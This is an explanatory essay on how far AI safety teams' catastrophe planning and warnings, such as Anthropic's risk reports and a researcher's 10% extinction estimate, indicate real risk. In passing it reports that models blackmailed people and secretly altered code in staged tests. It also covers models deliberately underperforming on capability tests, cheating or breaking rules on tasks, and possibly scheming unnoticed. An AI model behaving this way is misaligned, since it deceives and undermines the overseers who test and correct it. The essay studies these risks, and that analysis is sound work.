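# How far AI safety teams' worst-case planning predicts real risk

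## The dispute over safety teams' warnings

AI safety teams are researchers at AI companies and some government institutes who study how AI systems could do severe harm and try to prevent it. Much of what they write concerns disasters that have never happened. For example, a team describes the steps by which a model might help someone make a pathogen or escape its developer's control, then looks for signs that existing models could carry out any of them. Some of these researchers also warn the public. In September 2026, one of them put the chance that AI kills every human within a decade at more than one in ten.

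People disagree about how much weight to give safety teams' warnings. Some treat them as evidence of real danger because these teams are best placed to see it. Others think that people who plan for catastrophe come to expect one, or lead their audience to expect one, whatever the true odds.

### What safety teams do

A worst-case plan is a written account of how a severe harm could come about, made so that somebody can prevent or contain it. It is built around a threat model, which names who or what does the harm, by which steps and with which capabilities. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes its threat models every few months. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long. The overview *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* counts three threat models in it: misalignment in high-stakes settings (a model pursuing aims its developers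 did not intend), automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part rests on a chain of claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the rest. It also relies on the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient.

A team derives a capability threshold from the threat model. This is a level of model ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. The team then tests the AI model. Eastern Eye describes how Anthropic's staff use automated auditing tools to search for deception and put models into staged scenarios in which a harmful act would help with the assigned goal. In those simulations, models have blackmailed people and secretly changed code. The results inform a decision about safeguards,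 which can mean more monitoring, tighter security or sometimes a delay.

Government institutes test models from outside the companies, so what they can assess depends on what the companies share. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, the UK's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but Anthropic did not share its Claude Mythos 5.1 with any security body outside the United States. Private reviewers face similar limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

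### One threat model, from scenario to decision

Automated research and development is a good threat model to examine because outsiders have checked it more than once. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the scenario, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its own AI, so the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work. As this cycle repeats and speeds up, people have less time to check that each new model is safe before it helps to build its successor. The feared outcome is a system too capable for anyone to control.

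Anthropic's threshold for this scenario is the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

Testing whether a model has reached the threshold has proved difficult. The obvious method is to give the model research tasks and score it, but the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that models now score so near the top on Anthropic's best tests of this kind that the tests no longer tell them apart. In February 2026 Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from this route was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that claim. In August Anthropic rated the risk "low" and maintained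 that its models had not reached the threshold, but said that it was less confident than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration".

METR then spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a general capability index have climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). More computing power did not explain the change. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, although human researchers remained in control of the process. Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it from the public version, and METR concedes that readers must rely on its judgement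 more than they should have to.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because Anthropic set the threshold early, so that safeguards would be in place before the danger arose. A model can therefore cross it while the chance of disaster from that model stays small.

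It is less clear how firmly a crossed threshold binds the company. Under the current policy, senior executives and the board can veto a large advance in capability, but the company can change the policy whenever it likes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company, and OpenAI before it, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that is smarter than the smartest humans. In the most widely shared sentence of his announcement, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

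Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was correct. He said that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans, and he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". In a follow-up, which Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reproduces in part, he wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon likewise told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree.

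The exact wording of the warnings matters because it changed as they spread. Coxon's deadline is the end of the decade, about 2030, and Hubinger's is ten years off. Hubinger gave a lower bound, which some headlines reported as simply "10%". *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes the post accurately, but the summary attached to it adds that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in Hubinger's post. A probability that assumes safeguards fail is a weaker claim than one that already allows for the chance that they work. Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic, described a broader set of outcomes, writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

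Hubinger's figure is a specialist's opinion in his own field, while Coxon's thread is mostly testimony about what other insiders believe, along with his own judgement of where the race is heading. Coxon worked for three years at the two companies on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He was well placed to see how fast models were improving and to hear what colleagues said in private, but he did not write threat models or run safety tests. He had been at Anthropic for four months. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared what the pressure to win would do later.

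Coxon's and Hubinger's statements are not independent evidence, because Hubinger is one of the people whose fears Coxon was describing. Nor is Marks's remark, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". All three statements confirm that serious worry is common inside Anthropic, but outsiders can't learn from them what that worry is based on.

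Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. Some outsiders asked about motive, since both companies were approaching stock-market listings. Others accepted that the fear was sincere but disputed the interpretation of events behind it. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Peter Hall spoke to Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits. Dinaburg regards the summer's break-ins by AI agents as security incidents of a kind that better security practice can address. He declined to predict the future, though, and said that alignment looked much harder to work on than his own field.

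### A plan, a rating and a personal probability

Hubinger's 10% and the "low" in his employer's own report are answers to different questions, though they look odd side by side. Neither is the same as the plan that started the argument.

A plan describes a route to harm and what might block it. It need not include a probability, and a team may write a plan for an event it thinks very unlikely.

Anthropic's official "low" risk rating is narrower than it sounds, because it applies only to particular models over a particular period and takes the company's safeguards into account. A rating can therefore get worse even if the models stay the same. This happened to the rating for known chemical and biological weapons after Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, which filter users' requests and models' answers, had had a gap for eleven months. Ratings can also change in response to events.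 Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, and SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company cited its models' recent cybersecurity incidents. Each rating rests on an argument that outsiders can dispute, as METR did in its review of the February report.

A personal probability like Hubinger's is much broader. It includes systems that nobody has built, from any developer, and any route to the outcome over ten years. It also offers much less support that readers can inspect. Financial Express stressed that the figure was neither a scientific prediction nor an official Anthropic forecast, and Hubinger had called it personal.

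In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that misaligned actions by the company's model Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". The report lists Hubinger as one of its two internal reviewers. He need not have changed his mind by the following September, because his 10% is about where the whole line of development leads, not about Opus 4 alone.

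### Two claims that can both be true

The signal claim is that safety teams' plans and warnings should raise an outsider's estimate of the real risk. Its best support is that insiders see things first. Companies use models internally that are stronger than anything on sale, and Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include those unreleased models. Someone who saw only public releases could reasonably have thought that nothing had changed. Anthropic had reported early signs of acceleration in August, and Hubinger repeated in September that it was happening faster than expected. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team, which had inside access, did not expect to find a substantial speed-up but found one of about two times. That result largely supported the insiders' reports.

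However, METR tested only one step of the threat model. It measured how fast models were improving, not whether faster improvement leads to loss of control, let alone extinction. Mowshowitz relies on other arguments when he says that such a pace would probably kill everyone.

According to the inflation claim, planning for catastrophe makes the planners, or their audience, overestimate its probability. Nathan Lambert (2026) makes this case about the planners in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. He argues that people at the leading companies, Anthropic above all, operate with "a religious energy", and that an environment that treats extreme expectations as normal will distort anyone's judgement of technical progress. Coxon told WIRED that he had heard the phrase "crunch time" from Anthropic colleagues. Under the signal claim, this shows informed people reaching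 the same conclusion, but on Lambert's account the colleagues could as easily have picked up the view from one another.

People can misread a warning even if the planners behind it have made no mistake. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that most people who hear "10%" from somebody with Hubinger's job title will take it for an expert estimate, of the kind an epidemiologist might give. Epidemiologists can study earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one, so Gold wants researchers to explain the danger and leave the number out. This is a strong objection to the appearance of precision, but it doesn't show that 10% is too high, since an estimate of 1% would have no data behind it either. Lambert does think the figure is too high, and calls the probability of complete extinction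 so low that it isn't worth discussing, but that is also a personal probability.

The two claims can both be true, though people tend to argue as if one had to be false. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose an outsider starts with a 1% estimate of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that insiders are three times as likely to issue a warning like Hubinger's if catastrophe is coming as they are if it is not. Statisticians call that 3 the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by it gives 3 to 99, or just under 3%. The outsider ought to take the warning seriously, since it has nearly tripled the estimate. But if 3% is a fair reading of the evidence, the insider's 10% is still more than three times too high. For the warning alone to raise the outsider's estimate from 1% to 10%, the likelihood ratio would have to be 11.

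A warning can also carry no information even if the number in it happens to be right. This is the case if safety researchers would give the same warning in a safe world as in a dangerous one, because the likelihood ratio is then 1.

Lambert comes close to holding both claims. He grants that insiders have repeatedly been right about what AI would become able to do, more often than he has, and he thinks AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure deserve debate. But he doesn't think a good record of predicting capabilities makes insiders reliable at predicting their consequences. He expects human bottlenecks and the models' own weaknesses to limit AI's help with research, so that it yields much less than the insiders expect.

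## How planning for a disaster differs from predicting one

Someone who writes about an AI disaster may mean that it could happen, that it would happen if something else happened first, or that it will happen with some probability. Both critics and defenders of safety teams' warnings confuse these claims, though each claim needs different evidence.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI giving his own opinion, discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario in which each AI agent helps build its successor until one secretly makes the next even less faithful to its developers' aims. Barak thinks the scenario is less likely in light of the last few years, but he doesn't think "we can fully rule it out yet". This is a claim about what could happen, so to support it he needs only a coherent route from the present to the disaster, even if its probability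 is one in a million.

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises it as saying that everyone dies if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. A reader could accept this and still think extinction unlikely in the next ten years, because the claim doesn't cover how soon anyone will build such a system. Forecasting the risk means multiplying the chance that the claim is right by the chance that somebody builds the system within ten years. If those chances are 90% and 5%, the risk by this route is 4.5%, and any risk from other routes adds to it.

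Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger put the odds at over 10% within the next decade. His statement is a forecast because it specifies an event, a period and a probability.

Planners can prepare for a disaster without expecting it, as Barak does in his essay. He assumes that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly and asks how that might have happened. He guesses that the cause would be a "hot mess" of many smaller failures rather than a single event. This is a judgement about which disaster would be most likely if one occurred. He says he is not predicting dates, and he expects things to turn out well. He describes the bad outcomes anyway because a measure against one can make another worse. For example, restricting powerful models to a few trusted users might keep the models from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power among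 those users. A planner needs to know about that conflict regardless of which danger is more likely.

Adding detail to a planning scenario also tends to make it more useful but less probable. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating AI risk, reprints a scenario that a US government terrorism insurance programme sent to insurers for its 2024 data collection. A car bomb containing caesium-137 explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, with a light wind from the south-west. The insurers had to estimate what they would owe. The date had already passed without a bomb, so this was clearly not a prediction. The street corner and the wind let insurers work out which buildings and workers would be in the path of the dust. Each such detail makes that exact scenario less likely, but the total risk of an attack is the sum over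 all possible scenarios, including those nobody has written.

### The precaution rule

A planner can have good reason to act against a disaster that will probably never happen. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, and that the disaster has probability p. Without the precaution, the planner's average loss is p × L. With it, the planner pays C for certain. The precaution is therefore worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

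p > C/L.

If a precaution costs 1 and the loss would be 100, the threshold for taking the precaution is a 1% chance of the loss. Suppose a planner faces a hundred separate dangers, correctly judges that each has a probability of 1%, and takes a precaution against every one. On average, the planner breaks even, spending 100 to prevent one disaster that would have cost 100, and the other 99 precautions are not needed. If each danger had a probability of 5%, the same precautions would save 500 on average, and 95 of them would still not be needed.

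A long run of false alarms is compatible with good judgement but doesn't prove it. If a planner correctly gives each of a hundred dangers a 1% chance and prepares for them all, about 99 will probably never happen. A planner who wrongly gave each danger a 30% chance would have taken the same precautions and seen the same results. We could tell the two planners apart only if they had written down their probabilities.

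The rule needs adjusting when a precaution works only some of the time. A safeguard that would stop half of all attacks prevents half as much loss on average as one that would stop them all, so the threshold doubles from 1% to 2%.

The rule is even harder to apply to extinction, because L is almost impossible to state. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it and how vulnerable that value is, and notes that the value exposed could be all human life until the sun burns out. With a loss that large, C/L is so close to zero that the rule recommends nearly any precaution against nearly any scenario, so it no longer helps anyone choose between them. C can also be enormous in practice. If Barak is right that tight control of AI could end in a small group ruling everyone else, some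 precautions against extinction carry a risk of a different catastrophe.

### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

Under OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, a model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In July 2025 the company decided to treat ChatGPT agent, which carries out long tasks on a computer, as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give such help and was taking "a precautionary approach". OpenAI used almost the same words about its GPT-5 reasoning model soon afterwards.

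OpenAI's wording on hacking changed in more steps. The company said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, did not reach High in cybersecurity, but that it expected models to do so "in the near future". The next version did not reach High either, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, it again said that it had no definitive evidence, and explained that "we cannot rule out the possibility" that the model was capable enough.

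An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) applied the precaution rule in ordinary language. The employee could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to do severe harm, but thought releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusing certain requests and passing suspicious ones to expert reviewers. These cost little compared with an engineered epidemic, so even a small probability of one would justify them. Outsiders can infer that OpenAI judged the probability of harm (p) to be higher than the cost of the safeguards divided by the loss from an epidemic (C/L), but OpenAI gave a figure for neither. If it had cancelled the product, a much costlier step, outsiders could have inferred a higher p.

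OpenAI's High rating also does not measure how likely an attack is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capabilities are sources of risk and only one input to a risk estimate. For a capable model to contribute to a biological attack, somebody must want to carry one out, get past the safeguards, obtain materials and avoid detection, none of which OpenAI's rating covers.

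Much of this caution disappeared as other people repeated the news. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reports in its first sentence that the model "might" raise the risk, but its headline omits the "might". In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), although the company did not claim that in its own text.

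The new biology rating may not have marked a jump in ability. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the system card on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, the model performed similarly to earlier ones such as o3. If so, the main change between o3 and ChatGPT agent was in how much doubt OpenAI would tolerate before switching on its safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, approved of the decision, and its *Risky Business* lists rating a system High without definitive evidence among the practices that other developers should copy. Agreeing with that policy does not by itself give anyone a reason to think an attack is more likely.

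### When an alarm is evidence

Whether an alarm should change anyone's mind depends on how often it sounds when there is no danger. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI models, 20 are dangerous, so any one model has a 2% chance of being dangerous before it is tested. The table compares two safety teams that each sound an alarm for 90% of the dangerous models. The nervous team also sounds it for 60% of the safe models, and the selective team for 9%.

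| | Nervous team | Selective team |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that set off the alarm | 18 | 18 |
| Safe models that set off the alarm | 588 | 88 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous, given an alarm | about 3% | about 17% |

Both teams catch the same 18 dangerous models. The nervous team's alarm is only 1.5 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so it raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only slightly above 2%. The selective team's alarm is 10 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one.

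The nervous team may still be useful to the planners. When it stays silent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.5%. If the threshold for action is 1%, the planners should take the precaution after an alarm and can skip it after silence. The alarm helps them decide even though the public learns little from it. This is one reason a safety team can defend its warnings as responsible while an outsider can just as reasonably give them little weight.

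By February 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models", so another High rating in that field gave outsiders almost no information about the particular model. The cybersecurity rating was more informative because OpenAI had twice decided against a High rating before saying it could not rule one out. Nobody knows how much more informative it was, because there is no set of models known to be safe on which to count OpenAI's false alarms.

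### Scoring a warning

Forecasters who give probabilities can be checked if they give enough of them. The simplest check is calibration, which means, for example, that about one in ten of the events a forecaster gave a 10% chance should happen. Calibration isn't enough on its own, because if one in ten of a set of events happens, a forecaster who said 10% for every event is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped distinguish the events that happen from those that don't.

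The Brier score also rewards distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many events, and lower is better.

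Exaggerating a danger or playing it down makes the expected score worse. Suppose a researcher correctly believes an event has a 10% chance but announces 30% to get attention. The expected score is 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09, or 0.13, which is worse than the 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09, expected from announcing 10%.

A forecast can be scored only if it names an event that people can recognise and a date by which it should happen. Many AI warnings lack one or the other. When OpenAI wrote that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future", it gave no date and no probability. Two Codex releases later it treated a model as High, but its wording, "cannot rule out", doesn't establish that the model had crossed the threshold, so it doesn't confirm the forecast. Benthall makes a similar complaint about the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which Samuel Marks of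 Anthropic used in September. Benthall asks what could be similarly bad, because without an answer no one could tell whether the forecast had come true.

Press coverage can misstate a forecast's date even when the forecaster gave a clear one. A column in The Irish Times reported that Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10% by 2030, but he had said within the next decade. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction by the middle of 2030 would be only about 4%.

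Extinction forecasts are even harder to check, and better wording can't fix that. Nobody would be left to score the forecast after an extinction, and observers learn very little from a decade without one. If someone gives even odds to two views, one that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction each decade and another that the chance is 0.05%, then survival through the first decade has a probability of 90% under the first view and 99.95% under the second. Dividing each figure by their sum shows that surviving the decade moves the odds from 50:50 to only about 47:53. If the risk stayed constant, people would have to survive for roughly 280 years before the odds against the first view reached 95:5. Human survival to 2036 would therefore be hardly any evidence that Hubinger was wrong.

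### Precursors and conditional forecasts

Observers can learn far more in a few years from many warnings about smaller events than they can in a century from one warning about an enormous disaster. Suppose safety researchers publish 50 independent warnings, each with a deadline and each about a separate harm that people could recognise if it happened. If each warning has a 10% chance of coming true, as the worried view holds, the probability that three or more will come true is 89%. If each has only a 1% chance, as the sceptical view holds, the probability is 1.4%. So three or more true warnings would be over 60 times as likely on the worried view as on the sceptical one. If fewer than three come true, the evidence favours the sceptics by nearly nine to one.

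That calculation relies heavily on the warnings being independent. Fifty warnings that all depend on AI agents soon being able to work unsupervised for a week would mostly prove right or wrong together. They would count as only a few independent warnings, and three correct ones would be less impressive than they look.

It is worth watching for precursors, the smaller events that should come before the catastrophe if a threat model is right. In a threat model of AI takeover, for instance, models might first hide what they are doing from their overseers. Barak reasons this way when he says that people should be able to see some warning signs if events are heading towards the *AI 2027* scenario. In his view, current models cheat at the task they have been given or break rules to finish it, but don't pretend to do it while pursuing an unrelated goal. If models began to do that, he would have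 reason to change his mind.

Precursors test the early steps of a threat model but not the last one. AI agents that break into computers and go no further would cause the same early incidents as agents that eventually take over. A correct forecast of break-ins therefore supports the takeover forecast only to the extent that break-ins are more likely if a takeover is coming than if it isn't. Precursors may also go unnoticed. Barak mentions the argument that models may already be scheming too well for anyone to notice. He doesn't accept it, but he agrees that testing for scheming will get harder as models come to understand their situation better.

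Researchers can also make conditional forecasts about distant events. For example, a researcher might give a 20% chance of a serious loss of control within two years of AI starting to do most AI research. Someone who doubts that AI will reach that point can still discuss the 20%, and the two of them can find out whether they disagree about the speed of progress or about its consequences. The forecast can be scored only if the condition is met, and the warning itself may help prevent that by persuading a company to keep humans in charge of the research. Precautions also make ordinary forecasts hard to score, because a harm that people prevented looks the same in the records as one that was never going to happen.

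The companies that first hand their research to AI may be the most reckless ones, or those with the best safeguards. The accident rate after the handover would then partly depend on which kind of company had chosen it, so a careful developer couldn't simply apply that rate to its own plans.

### Whether unscored probabilities mean anything

If extinction forecasts can't be scored, one response is to stop making them. Gold accepts that technical people can use subjective probabilities to compare their beliefs and revise them given new information, and he objects only to publishing those probabilities. He approvingly cites a post by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, which argues that it is irresponsible for technologists to spread fear of extinction.

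The Irish Times cites two estimates from a book on prediction by Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford. In 2023, a group of nine expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. Another study, of 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and other experts, put the chance of AI-caused extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. Véliz concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", and so reveal little about the world. She also thinks attention to them does harm, because frightened people may hand power to those who promise safety.

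Some of that scatter arises because killing most of humanity is a broader event than extinction, and because the first group's deadline is a century later. But it is hard to believe that these differences account for a factor of 80, and disagreement on that scale is a good reason to distrust any single figure. Some figures can still be more accurate than others. Véliz herself judges that the superforecasters are "probably closer to an accurate prediction", which she could not say if the numbers were meaningless.

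Carpenter and colleagues describe a deeper problem, which is that some of the harms from advanced AI may be ones nobody has thought of. People who estimate the risk of a new drug already know what liver damage is, and the open question is how often it will occur. A probability has to be the probability of some event, and Carpenter and colleagues write that when analysts can't list the events, probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning".

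The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a regulator turns down a safeguard that costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100. Unless it has some other reason, it is acting as though the chance of that loss were below 1%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, in effect conceded both sides of this argument when he spoke to the BBC in September. According to International Business Times, he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and also that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate.

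I think the reply succeeds against the claim that people can do without such judgements, but it proves less than its users would like. A decision shows only whether someone's estimate is above or below their threshold for acting. Someone who would adopt an easy safeguard at a 1% risk doesn't need to settle whether the true figure is 3% or 10%, and can follow Gold's advice to explain the danger without giving a number. For a drastic measure, such as halting the development of stronger models, the threshold might lie somewhere between 3% and 10%. The decision would then depend on the number, and unfortunately nobody has a track record that would justify trusting their estimate.

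### Joining scenarios to estimates

Several researchers have proposed ways to pair scenarios with estimates of their likelihood while keeping the two distinct. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett (2023) borrow risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They class scenario analysis as a way to identify risks, and turn to other methods to judge how likely those risks are. In the Delphi technique, an organiser collects and combines forecasts from experts, who can take part anonymously. Cross-impact analysis adds questions about how one event would change the chance of another, which matters because the steps of an AI disaster are rarely independent. Koessler and Schuett warn that none of these methods will be sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI.

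Touzet and colleagues want developers to combine scenarios and estimates in a single risk model, which would trace each step from a hazard to a harm and attach a likelihood and a severity to it. They argue that estimates need scenarios to cover the full range of risks, and that nobody can weigh a scenario against the cost of preventing it without an estimate. In one arrangement they sketch, developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a level of risk fixed in advance. They don't think probabilities are enough. In each of the five industries they studied, from nuclear power to submarines, safety rules also include firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees because they don't understand well enough how their AI models work.

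The proposal in *Dark Speculation* bears most directly on the fear that people who imagine disasters will overrate them. Carpenter and colleagues would have one team write detailed catastrophes, much like the Atlanta bomb, and a separate group of insurance underwriters assign the probabilities and losses. Decision-makers would then see the combined results, and the process would repeat. The authors describe the total loss by time t with a formula from insurance:

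X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. An analyst who uses only past events leaves out disasters that haven't happened yet, and so will underestimate the total. New scenarios add these missing disasters. The underwriters are independent of the writers, so a vivid story doesn't get a high probability just because its author worked hard on it.

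Carpenter and colleagues derive the benefits from a mathematical model, so the benefits depend on the model's assumptions. The underwriters would also have no claims history for AI catastrophes. They may be less attached to a scenario than its author, but they would still be guessing, and I expect their early figures would be little better than anyone else's. The arrangement would, however, provide a written record of who estimated what, and people could check those estimates against the smaller disasters in the set.

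### The complaint that safety plans reassure too much

Critics such as Gold and Véliz worry that talk of catastrophe makes the danger look too large. Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer worry that the companies' own plans make it look too small. Their review, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, covers the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025. It appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long concerned with extinction from AI, though the three speak only for themselves.

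Collman and colleagues found that none of the policies included a process for estimating probabilities. A company would set thresholds and test for them without stating how likely it was to have overlooked a danger, how often its tests would miss a capability, or how much risk would remain after safeguards. They argue that by omitting these estimates, a company implicitly claims that whatever its policy leaves out is small enough to ignore. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the subject well enough. Collman and colleagues think a company that understands a risk poorly should give a wide estimate rather than none.

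When a company doesn't report how often its tests miss dangerous models, it is hard to tell how much risk remains after a model passes. Suppose that a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch 80% of dangerous models, a model that passes still has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If they catch only 20%, because the model deliberately underperforms or the testers ask the wrong questions, the chance is about 8%. In both cases, the company announces that the model did not reach the threshold.

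The companies have since changed their policies. Anthropic now publishes overall ratings such as "low" with its reasoning, which partly answers the complaint, but readers still have to guess what number "low" stands for. Collman and colleagues would prefer a number, even a guess, and cite NASA as an organisation that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. They expect critics to attack any figure an AI company publishes, and see that as much of the reason to publish one.

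Gold's objection applies to their demand, since a company's figure for total risk would have no more of a track record behind it than Hubinger's 10%. The figure would be easier to examine, however, if the company also published the error rates of its tests and the expected reliability of its safeguards, because outsiders can measure some of those. The critics' own forecast is harder to examine because they call the likelihood of extinction-level disasters from this research "very high", which is no easier to score than a company's "low".

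## Whether imagining a disaster makes it seem likelier

The inflation claim depends on the assumption that people who spend their working lives picturing a disaster will come to think it likelier than it is. Psychologists have tested part of this assumption since the 1970s, in studies about elections, car engines and the Cold War. They mostly find that imagining an event makes it seem likelier. It is harder to show that people then overestimate its likelihood, because someone who had never thought about the event may have started with too low an estimate.

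### Imagining and explaining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning, and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated a Carter victory as more likely than the others did, although the exercise had given neither group any news about the candidates.

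A second experiment, with 93 undergraduates, had a more mixed result. Students who imagined a good season for the previous year's college football champions were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game than students who imagined a bad one. But the two groups' predictions of the team's season record did not differ in the same way. If imagining success had changed the students' whole view of the team, it should have changed both predictions.

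Carroll attributed the effect to availability, the habit of judging an event likely when it comes to mind easily. Earlier researchers had thought that an event would seem likelier only after people explained the chain of causes leading to it. In Carroll's experiments, students who also explained the event gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it.

Derek Koehler reviewed studies of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He proposed a different mechanism, in which people temporarily assume that the possibility is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. Meanwhile, they look less hard for evidence against it and think less about the alternatives. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) call the resulting overestimation pervasive and write that naming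 a future outcome is enough to produce some of it.

Koehler's mechanism is a problem for the inflation claim because it could bias safety teams towards either worry or reassurance. Someone writing a threat model has to assume temporarily that the attack works, while someone writing the safety argument in a company's risk report has to assume temporarily that it doesn't, and then show how well the evidence fits. If Koehler is right, the first writer should end up too worried and the second too reassured. Anthropic's misalignment rating, for instance, depends on the claim that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and somebody at the company had to argue for that claim.

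### Why detail persuades

As the Atlanta car bomb scenario illustrated, each added detail makes a scenario less probable, because the probability of A and B together can't exceed the probability of B alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy and published the best-known experiments on it in 1983.

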